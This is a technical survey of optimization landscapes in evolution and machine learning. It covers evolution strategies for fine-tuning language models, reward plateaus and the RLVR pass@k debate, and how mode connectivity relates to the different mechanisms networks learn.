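In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) replaced the gradient with random changes and left the network and its loss unchanged. At each step, they added a small random number with standard deviation σ to each weight. They always kept the change if the loss U did not rise. If it rose by ΔU, they kept the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β made them less likely to accept an increase in loss.

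They proved that when σ is small enough, the weights follow

dw/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U + noise

The average over many runs is therefore ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the search never accepts a higher loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

A small mutation changes the loss only through its component along the gradient. About half of all mutations have a downhill component, and selection keeps those. Their components in other directions are random, so they cancel out when averaged over many runs, but not within a single run. In the largest network that Whitelam and colleagues tested, with 7,489 weights, each step typically moves the weights about 150 times as far sideways as downhill. Even so, the weights averaged over 100 runs closely matched those that gradient descent produced.

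Sideways movement barely changes the loss where the surface is flat but raises it where the surface curves upward. Whitelam (2026) uses this in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* to estimate how much slower mutation is than gradient descent. The genetic algorithm is elitist, meaning that the best of a parent's M mutants replaces it only if the mutant's loss is no higher than the parent's. When mutations are small, the algorithm follows normalized gradient descent, in which the step length doesn't depend on the slope, with different amounts of noise along the gradient and across it.

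With one offspring per generation, the slowdown is roughly

2π × (sum of the curvatures)/(largest curvature)

If a billion weights all had the same curvature, mutation would be about six billion times slower than following the gradient. But networks typically have a few sharply curved directions and many nearly flat ones. Whitelam cites measurements in which the k-th largest curvature is proportional to k^(−a), with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. For a billion weights, mutation would then be about 2,000 times slower if a is 0.8, but only 25 times slower if a is 1.3. The shape of the landscape therefore largely determines how much slower a search is without a gradient.

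Adding more offspring per generation helps surprisingly little. Having a thousand instead of one moves the parent only about eight times as far downhill, but requires a thousand times as many evaluations.

Whitelam calls the slowdown estimate a scaling argument, not a proof, because it assumes that the surface curves upward in every direction with fixed curvature. The match with gradient descent fails near minima and saddles, where the gradient is too small compared with the curvature. Both results also require mutations that can be as small as necessary, but the smallest change to DNA replaces, adds or removes a nucleotide, and that can disable a protein.

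### Evolution strategies with billions of weights

In 2017, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues trained networks with a genetic algorithm that used only mutation. Qiu, Gan and colleagues report in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) that this work and later studies had encouraging results on networks with up to about four million weights. They fine-tuned language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

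They used an evolution strategy, which combines mutants instead of choosing one. Each step creates N copies of the model, adds random noise εₙ to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then updates the original weights:

w_new = w + α(1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

Here α is the learning rate and Zₙ is how many standard deviations a copy's score lies above the average. Ridenhour shows that when the population is very large, a closely related method, which averages the copies in proportion to their fitness, follows Lande's equation exactly.

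Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
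| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods used the same number of example evaluations, and the researchers tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model but not those of the evolution strategy. The comparison is good evidence that the evolution strategy works on Countdown, but its large lead over reinforcement learning may not hold in general. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, describe their version only as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks.

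The small population is the more surprising result. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) says it overturns a long-held assumption that evolution strategies need populations in the thousands. With 30 copies of a model with 8 billion weights, each update would move the model about 16,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient because of random noise, even if the reward changed smoothly. Training still succeeds, so most of this sideways movement must be nearly harmless. That suggests the reward is almost flat in most directions around a pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few directions, but they didn't test this.

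Large populations can also reveal curvature. *On the Covariance-Hessian Relation in Evolution Strategies* (Shir and Yehudayoff, 2018) proved that on quadratic landscapes, the selected mutants spread out most in the flattest directions, and that their spread approaches inverse proportion to the curvature as the population grows. This can't explain success with 30 copies, because they span at most 30 of the billions of directions.

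The flatness may be a product of earlier training. Qiu and colleagues started from models already trained by gradient descent, so their results describe the landscape near good solutions, not the route there from random weights. Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch required large populations. They tested populations of up to 1,048,576, which they made feasible by building each mutation of a weight matrix from two much smaller matrices. They also proved that, for a broad class of objectives, including some with sudden jumps, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient if the noise per weight shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows.

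The search method can affect the result even when both methods use gradients. Yu and Morozov found higher barriers between solutions from their curvature-based method than between solutions from the other method, and this difference remained when they stopped each method at its best test loss.

### Crossing valleys with different acceptance rules

The reverse test keeps a rugged, discrete landscape fixed and changes the search. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) does this for strings of n bits, comparing an elitist algorithm, which never accepts a worse string, with two that sometimes do. One of these two accepts a mutation with the probability that it would fix in a population, as in the theory of valley crossing by drift.

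The elitist algorithm flips each bit with probability 1/n and can cross a valley only by flipping all the necessary bits at once. For a string of 100 bits, a jump that needs two particular flips takes about 27,000 attempts on average, and one that needs five takes about 26 billion, however deep the valley is.

The other two algorithms cross the valley one bit at a time, so its depth matters much more than its length. In the Metropolis algorithm, which uses the same acceptance rule as Whitelam and colleagues, the chance of accepting every step of a descent of depth D is e^(−βD), however many steps it takes. A long, shallow valley can therefore stop an elitist search but not one that accepts losses, while a short, deep valley can do the opposite.

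All three algorithms search the same landscape, so the comparison isolates the effect of the search rule. But Oliveto and colleagues built that landscape as a single narrow path with no way around the valley. The choice of rule may matter much less in a landscape with many bypasses.

### Networks with discrete weights

Networks with discrete weights have a neural network's objective but a search space like that of genotypes. If each of n weights is either −1 or 1, the possible settings form a hypercube, as do genotypes with two alleles per locus. In the earlier example with one pair of weights, the barrier between the two perfect settings rises from ½ to 2, because changing either weight alone makes the product −1. Either change alone increases the loss, but making both restores a perfect setting, so the two weights show reciprocal sign epistasis.

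Developers usually train binary networks by keeping a continuous copy of each weight, which they update with an approximate gradient and round when the network runs. This method's success is therefore weak evidence about how well searching the hypercube directly would work.

Sarkar and colleagues ran a more direct test, though not with binary weights. They used an evolution strategy to train a language model from scratch, storing its weights as 8-bit integers, which have 256 possible values. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model with continuous weights that they trained by gradient descent. This shows that training can succeed without continuous weights or backpropagation, at least when the discrete steps are fairly fine and the population is very large. The two models had different designs, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution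 is the better method.

### Evolution as a form of learning

Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, go further and treat evolution itself as learning. Their first principle is that every evolving system minimizes some loss function, which takes the place of fitness. They regard both natural selection and stochastic gradient descent as learning algorithms that rely on chance. They even attribute the discreteness of genes to learning, in which the variables that change most slowly become digital and start to replicate.

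They also emphasize conflicts between levels, such as the one between a cell's tendency to divide and the body's need to control division. They compare these conflicts to the competing interactions in a spin glass, which can settle into many states with similarly low energy. If the comparison holds, evolution and training could each reach any of many comparable optima, and their histories determine which one they reach.

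However, Vanchurin and colleagues assume that every evolving system has a loss function and do not derive it from population genetics. Selection can lower mean fitness, as Fisher objected to Wright, so mean fitness cannot serve as that function in general. When an individual's fitness depends on what others in the population do, the landscape changes as the population evolves.

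## When do valleys return in reinforcement learning?

Valleys return in reinforcement learning when an agent has to combine actions that lower its reward separately and raise it only together. Flat regions are also common, because an agent learns only from the actions it tries and has no slope to follow if none of them succeeds. Language models often encounter these regions when they train on problems with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training can lead models to solutions they would almost never have found before.

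### How an agent learns from its own actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions and receives rewards. Its policy gives the probability π(a) of each action a, usually computed by a neural network. Training tries to maximize the expected reward J, so it climbs a reward surface instead of descending a loss surface. Policy-gradient methods use the formula

∇J = average of R(a)∇ln π(a)

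Here R(a) is the reward for action a, and the average is over the agent's own choices. The agent estimates this average from a sample of attempts. Most methods first subtract the average reward from R(a), which makes the estimate less noisy. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose only one action succeeds, with a reward of 1, and the agent chooses it with probability p. If the network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, the slope of J with respect to the successful action's score is p(1 − p). When p is one in a million, the slope is also about one in a million. A sample of 1,000 attempts then has a 0.1 per cent chance of including a success, and without one the estimated gradient contains no information about which action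 succeeds. Evolution strategies, which vary the weights instead of the actions, have the same problem if every copy of the network fails.

### Two actions that are useful only together

Suppose an agent can take two actions, A and B. It receives nothing if it takes neither, loses 0.1 if it takes only one, and gains 1 if it takes both. If it chooses them independently, with probabilities p and q, its expected reward is

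J = 1.2pq − 0.1(p + q)

The slope for p is 1.2q − 0.1, which is negative when q is below 1/12, and the slope for q depends on p in the same way. This is reciprocal sign epistasis in a policy, because the sign of each slope depends on the other probability. If both probabilities are below 1/12, the gradient pushes both towards zero, although an agent that always took both actions would gain 1. More samples wouldn't help, because these slopes are exact.

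Any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) must pass through a point where p or q is 1/12, and the expected reward there is −1/120. The valley is therefore less than 0.01 deep, which is much less than the penalty for taking one action alone. But gradient ascent with small steps can't cross even a shallow valley.

The valley disappears if the agent has a separate probability for each of the four joint choices: neither, A alone, B alone and both. Expected reward is then a weighted average of the four rewards, so moving probability to "both" always raises it. Because the four probabilities add up to 1, this policy needs three numbers, one more than a policy that chooses A and B independently. The extra number lets the agent make one action more likely when it takes the other, which is an extradimensional bypass.

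However, this bypass crosses a plateau. If p and q were both 0.01, the agent would take both actions only once in 10,000 attempts, and the slope towards "both" would be just as small.

An agent can also choose in sequence, as a language model does when it produces one token after another. Suppose it first decides whether to take A, and its probability of taking B depends on that decision. If it never takes either action, its probability of taking B after A has no effect on its reward. That probability could rise to 1 without lowering the reward, and taking A would then increase the reward. But for the same reason, there is no gradient to raise the probability.

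### Sparse rewards and deceptive rewards

Plateaus are common when rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent rarely receives them. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (*Cliff Diving*, 2022) plotted the reward surfaces of 27 standard environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. They trained an agent in each and measured how its expected reward changed when they moved its weights in two random directions.

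The reward surface was often one broad hill in simple control tasks, but it was usually flat or very noisy in Atari games with sparse rewards. The plot for Private Eye, for example, showed a large region of zero reward and a much higher peak far away. These plots are only suggestive, because a slice in two random directions can miss an uphill route along one of the thousands of other directions.

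A deceptive reward has a slope that leads to a poor solution. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) studied an agent in a 5 by 5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. The gradient was calculated exactly, so unlucky samples couldn't cause failures. About 25 per cent of random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward. A valley of poor policies lay on the straight line between the two solutions, though a curved path might have avoided it.

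One remedy is to reward the agent for keeping its choices random. The extra reward is proportional to the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a). When Ahmed and colleagues added this reward and gradually reduced it during training, no starting policy ended at the smaller reward. In the example with actions A and B, an entropy reward with a weight of 0.02 is enough to remove the valley. Entropy rises steeply as an almost certain choice becomes less certain, and this gain outweighs the small loss of reward from trying one action alone.

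Randomness in a policy averages the reward over many actions, much as a varied population averages fitness over many genotypes. In simulations of two walking robots, Hopper and Walker, more random policies led to final rewards two to eight times as high. But in a third simulation, HalfCheetah, all levels of randomness led to similar rewards. The results were averages of only five runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

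### Exploring without a reward to follow

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dealt with deceptive rewards by ignoring the objective during the search. Their method, novelty search, is an evolutionary algorithm that selects individuals whose behaviour differs most from earlier behaviour. In one test, a simulated robot had to navigate a maze. Selecting the robots that ended closest to the goal was deceptive, because it favoured robots that ended in nearby dead ends.

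Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search significantly outperformed selection for the objective, both in the maze and in training a two-legged robot to walk. In harder mazes, selection for the objective almost always failed, while novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt. A maze has a limited number of places where a robot can end up, so a search for new ones eventually covers most of it. With many more possible behaviours, a search could keep finding new ones without getting closer to a useful one.

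*Go-Explore* (2019) used a related idea to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must perform precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. The algorithm has two phases:

1. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. It can therefore build on earlier progress that earned no reward.
2. It uses the best action sequences from the first phase as demonstrations, and trains a policy that still works when the game varies at random.

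Go-Explore scored 43,763 points on average without specific knowledge of the game. When the researchers gave it some simple knowledge, it averaged 666,474, and its best run scored over 18 million. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a later version could substantially exceed the human record of 1.2 million. These results show that a search can cross long plateaus when it can save its progress and return to it. This is easiest in a simulator, which can restore an earlier state exactly.

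### Reward cliffs

A reward cliff is a place where the expected reward stays level or rises for a short distance along the gradient and then drops sharply. A small enough step would stop before the edge, so the cliff doesn't block the way up. But a step past the edge can do lasting damage, because the agent has to collect its next training examples with its new, worse policy. In supervised learning, the examples stay the same after a bad step.

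To find out whether cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues chose 12 saved policies whose gradient pointed towards a cliff and 12 whose gradient did not. They trained each a little further with two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, and repeated this with eight combinations of settings. PPO limits how much an update can change the probability of an action.

A2C lowered the reward at cliffs with all eight combinations, by 0.3 to 8.5 per cent on average, and raised it away from cliffs with seven of them. PPO never changed the average reward by more than 0.4 per cent in either group.

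The results for A2C are good evidence that the cliffs are real. The evidence that PPO gets past cliffs well is weaker, because PPO made almost no progress where there were no cliffs either. Sullivan and colleagues also raised the learning rate in some tests so that the steps would reach the cliff, so the experiment doesn't show how often cliffs disrupt ordinary training.

### When every attempt fails

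Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem, and a program checks whether its final answer is correct or its code passes tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, its advantage is

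A_i = (r_i − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time fails all eight attempts 92 per cent of the time.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds also give no gradient. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that when a model with 9 billion weights attempted each school mathematics problem four times, 69 per cent of 800 groups gave no gradient, because their attempts either all failed or all succeeded. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that models performed worse when a larger share of problems had no successful attempt, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't show that the missing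 gradients caused the worse performance, since a weaker model would fail more often anyway.

### Does this training lead to new solutions?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute by comparing trained models with their base models on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has an expected pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k on that problem.

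The table gives their results for a model with 7 billion weights before and after 450 steps of GRPO, as percentages.

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 9.9 | 42.5 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| Similar new problems | 10.2 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| MATH500 | 34.5 | 76.3 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

Training made the model much more reliable, but it solved slightly fewer problems when it had 256 attempts. This can happen if training raises the model's success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, so its pass@256 is 99 per cent. If training raises one success rate to 95 per cent and lowers the other to 0.01 per cent, average pass@1 rises from 2 to about 48 per cent, but average pass@256 falls to about 51 per cent.

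Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and on programming and visual problems. On a set of 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. They also checked the base model's rare correct answers by hand and found that most came with at least one valid line of reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They conclude that RLVR mostly makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce.

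Other researchers disagreed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites two replies from 2025. One reported that longer, carefully controlled training does extend what models can solve. The other reported improvements when models were scored on their reasoning as well as their answers.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@256 can fall even when a model has found new solutions. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100 per cent. Further training on the problem can't noticeably raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems.

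In their main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model had solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly attributes most of the benefit of its own training method to preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

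Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. They gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so these problems still affected the weights. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two difficult test sets. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* explains that training on failures can help because making them less likely must make success more likely. On average, such updates follow the gradient of pass@k, where k is the group size. But that gradient is roughly proportional to the chance of success, so for nearly impossible problems it is too small to distinguish from noise.

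Chen and colleagues also developed a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3 per cent to 63.3 per cent, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On three larger test sets, the method stayed within half a percentage point of the base model, so it mainly prevented losses.

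These results are good evidence that a lower pass@256 doesn't rule out new solutions. They are weaker evidence that training found solutions the base model could never produce, because a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of remaining unsolved after 256.

Studies also disagree about what changes inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the distribution of a model's outputs but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both could be true, since they concern different parts of a model's internal activity.

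### Ways across the plateau

Some methods avoid wasting computation on a plateau but don't cross it. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), a method called DAPO detects groups whose attempts all have the same reward and replaces them with new samples. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, this required three to six times as many samples per batch. DAPO also leaves out the problems that the model never solves.

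Partial rewards can turn a plateau into a slope. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends rewards with a range of values so that failed attempts can still earn different scores. For instance, a program that passes seven of ten tests could earn more than one that passes two. But partial rewards can be deceptive if they favour attempts that look promising but don't lead to a solution. *VeriGate* (2026) limits this risk by using a model's scores for individual steps only where the final reward gives no information.

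A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, can help without changing the reward. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "Multiplicative Barrier", in which the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If a model performs each step correctly 80 per cent of the time, it completes a 60-step solution about once in 650,000 attempts. Practice on shorter problems might raise its reliability to 95 per cent per step. It would then complete the long solution about 5 per cent of the time, and almost a third of groups of eight attempts would include a success. The model would be using familiar steps to produce a practically new solution, which suggests that part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability.

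Cai and colleagues combined a curriculum with help from a teacher. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They then trained it briefly on worked solutions to ten problems of each kind, ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the process three times.

Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a test problem 256 times, 226 became solvable, but the models no longer solved 38 problems that the base models had solved. Results for ordinary RLVR varied widely. One model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, while another's on MATH500 fell from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent.

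Cai and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions. The worked solutions may have moved the models across the plateau, and reinforcement learning may then have made the new methods reliable. Some of the gains may also have come from better formatting. One of the base models solved only 15 per cent of MATH500 problems at the first attempt, which is surprisingly low for a model already trained to reason at length.

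Pretraining is the most important way across a valley, because it gives a model some chance of success before reinforcement learning begins. Yue and colleagues argue that exploring the enormous number of possible texts from scratch would be nearly impossible. A model that chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

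Pretraining doesn't have this problem, because the text provides the correct next token. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and its slope with respect to the token's score has size 1 − p. When p is one in a million, this slope is about a million times as steep as the slope p(1 − p) in reinforcement learning. But pretraining also affects which solutions the model tries later. Reinforcement learning may almost never sample a solution that is very different from anything the model is likely to produce.

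## What do the two kinds of landscape imply about reachable internal structures?

A low-loss path between two networks means that training could in principle turn one into the other, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Networks with the same loss can work in different ways, and the random seed, the starting weights and what the network has already learned partly determine which one training produces. The available steps constrain evolution more strictly, because every ancestor has to survive and reproduce, but the difference is smaller than the shapes of the two landscapes suggest.

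### What selection theorems claim

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth introduced the term "selection theorem" for a result about the kind of agent favoured by natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition in a broad class of environments. Such results can concern an agent's goals or its world model, the internal representation it uses to predict its surroundings.

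The best-known examples are coherence theorems. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the apple. After all three swaps, it has its original apple and three fewer pennies. Coherence theorems show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Many of these theorems assume the agent has no internal state, which is false of humans and many trained networks.

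*Understanding Selection Theorems* describes the theorems as showing what the optima look like for a class of environments. That is only one of three claims that someone might make about a structure:

1. The structure would score well.
2. A route leads to it, made of steps that the search can take.
3. The search takes that route in the time available.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. On Kaznatcheev's single-peaked landscapes, a short uphill path always leads to the best genotype, but a population that always takes the steepest step misses that path. In the DHFR landscape, the high peaks share one basin, and chance largely decides which of them a population reaches. Measurements of a landscape's shape mostly concern the second claim, so researchers also have to run the search to test the third.

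### Does evolution need a ladder of viable intermediates?

Evolution can reach a structure through harmful steps. Digital organisms, for example, evolved the EQU function through some steps that more than halved their fitness. The common argument that evolution can reach only structures with a series of viable intermediates is therefore false if "viable" means that no step is harmful, as people often intend. It must be true if "viable" means only able to reproduce, since every ancestor reproduced.

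Still, the exceptions are limited, because each extra harmful intermediate makes a valley far slower to cross. If a structure needs several parts that are all harmful until the last one is in place, evolution will almost certainly not build it through those harmful stages. There may be another route, as there was for the bones of the mammalian ear.

### Does connectedness free gradient descent from its route?

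There is a parallel argument that gradient descent has no such restriction. Bad local minima seem to be rare in large networks, and low-loss paths connect the good solutions. Training should therefore reach whatever structure the objective favours, and the result should depend less on which steps were available than it does in evolution.

The premise about paths is mostly right for trained networks, although some narrow networks have separate zero-loss regions. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because gradient descent moves down slopes and a level path has none.

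A network with two weights shows the problem. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training data, both features always equal the desired output, which is 1 or −1. The loss is

ℓ = ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The slope is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them equally and the difference between them stays the same. If w₁ and w₂ start at 0.6 and 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If they start at 0 and 0.6, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, and the zero-loss line connects them. But if a new input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first network outputs 0.6 and the second outputs −0.6.

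The same is true of the much larger networks along low-loss curves. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that these networks make different predictions on test examples.

### Text classifiers that follow different rules

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined whether barriers between networks correspond to differences in how they generalize. They studied copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the same data. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier.

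In the main task, MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some models take a shortcut and check only whether the sentences share words. Such a model would conclude from "The judge thanked the clerk" that the clerk thanked the judge. The researchers tested for this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts give wrong answers.

They then took the five best and five worst models on the shared-word pairs and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along straight lines between them. Models within each group were well connected, but barriers separated the two groups. This was surprising because all the models started from the same pretrained weights, and earlier work on images had found that to be enough for linear connectivity. Differences in neuron order don't seem to explain the barriers, since the researchers searched for a better order and found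 that the neurons already matched.

To group a larger set of models, they used the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models. Suppose the loss is 0.4 at both ends of a line and in the middle, but 0.1 at the quarter points. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above 0.4, but the convexity gap is 0.3 because the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.4 between the two low points. Groups based on this gap predicted performance on HANS much better than the sharpness of each minimum did.

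Models in both groups tended to use shortcuts. Those in the smaller group treated sentences as unordered sets of words. Those in the larger group took account of syntax but tended to accept any sentence that was a grammatical part of the other. Juneja and colleagues also found distinct groups in a task about duplicate questions. In a third task, about grammatical acceptability, models outside the main group were extremely rare.

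As training on the duplicate questions continued, models near the edge of a group sometimes moved to the other group, while those near the centre became more firmly established in their own. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the groups are separate local minima that trap training. The results suggest that many runs settle on a rule early, but a barrier on the straight line between two models doesn't prove they are in separate minima, because a curved path might avoid it.

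Another result shows that training may not take an available route. Halfway between two models that relied on shared words, the loss on the HANS pairs was lower than for either model. Training had not found these weights, although they were nearby and within a region of low ordinary loss. However, the lower loss on HANS did not always mean more correct answers.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that even a small disturbance during the fine-tuning of BERT or of a language model with a billion weights can lead to a loss barrier between the disturbed run and the original. The barriers were higher when the disturbance came earlier and when fine-tuning began from a later stage of pretraining.

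### Image classifiers that use different cues

To produce networks with different mechanisms, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the object's class. A network could then identify the class from the object or, more easily, from the box. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. A network that ignores the box is therefore dissimilar to one that relies on it.

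Low-loss curves joined networks of the two kinds, but straight lines between them crossed a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the neurons. Lubana and colleagues also argue that, with enough extra parameters, a low-loss path always exists between two solutions, however different their mechanisms are. We therefore can't infer which mechanism a network uses from the existence of such a path.

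They then tested whether further training would remove a network's reliance on the box. They trained networks on data in which 60 per cent of the images had boxes, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives their percentage accuracy after fine-tuning. In the last column, the photograph is unrelated to the class, and only the box indicates the class.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, unrelated photograph |
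|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

All three networks did about equally well on images without boxes. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still usually gave the class indicated by the box when the photograph showed something else. The fine-tuning images contained no boxes, so a network's response to boxes had no effect on its loss, and the loss had no slope toward relying on them less.

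The connectivity-based method adds two terms to the loss. One favours a barrier on the straight line back to the original network, and the other favours similar internal activity for images with and without boxes. The method worked well here but less well on CIFAR-100, where networks trained with cues in 90 per cent of images still scored 73 per cent on images with a cue and only 29 per cent on images without one. It also uses images with boxes, which ordinary fine-tuning did not, so its success doesn't show that creating a barrier is enough.

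Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains on the straight line between two networks after allowing for their symmetries, the networks must have different mechanisms. They proved this only for a simple network on simplified data. Networks with different mechanisms can also lack such a barrier, as the two-weight example shows. Lubana and colleagues expected neuron order to be the only symmetry that mattered in practice, but Theus and colleagues later found that other symmetries account for much of the barrier between transformers. A barrier that remains after reordering neurons is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms in transformers.

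### Equal accuracy with different rules and circuits

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules, one that accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and one that accepts only properly nested strings. The data contained no strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the first rule.

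Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules disagreed, one group of models mostly followed the counting rule and another mostly followed the nesting rule. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and random seed, but no model with one layer learned the nesting rule.

A third group judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. That rule would have failed on half of the incorrect training strings, but these models didn't make those mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest that a circuit from early in training had survived, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a network's behaviour can depend on how it was built as well as on what its objective rewards. All these models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which steadily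 shrinks weights.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports training runs in which a network alternated between two grammatical rules on unfamiliar examples while its training loss and its accuracy on familiar examples stayed stable. This resembles a population drifting along a neutral network, and it suggests that training can sometimes move between structures at nearly constant loss.

Networks that give the same answers can work differently inside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. All were 100 per cent accurate. They replaced the activity of a few hidden units with those units' activity on another input, and checked whether the network's answer changed to the one for that input. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90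 per cent of the time. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They found similar differences between language models that varied only in their random seed. In one model, the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name grew from two attention heads to three and shrank back to two in the second half of training. But the count depends on a threshold, so a small change in one head can alter it. Two circuits of different sizes may also use the same method.

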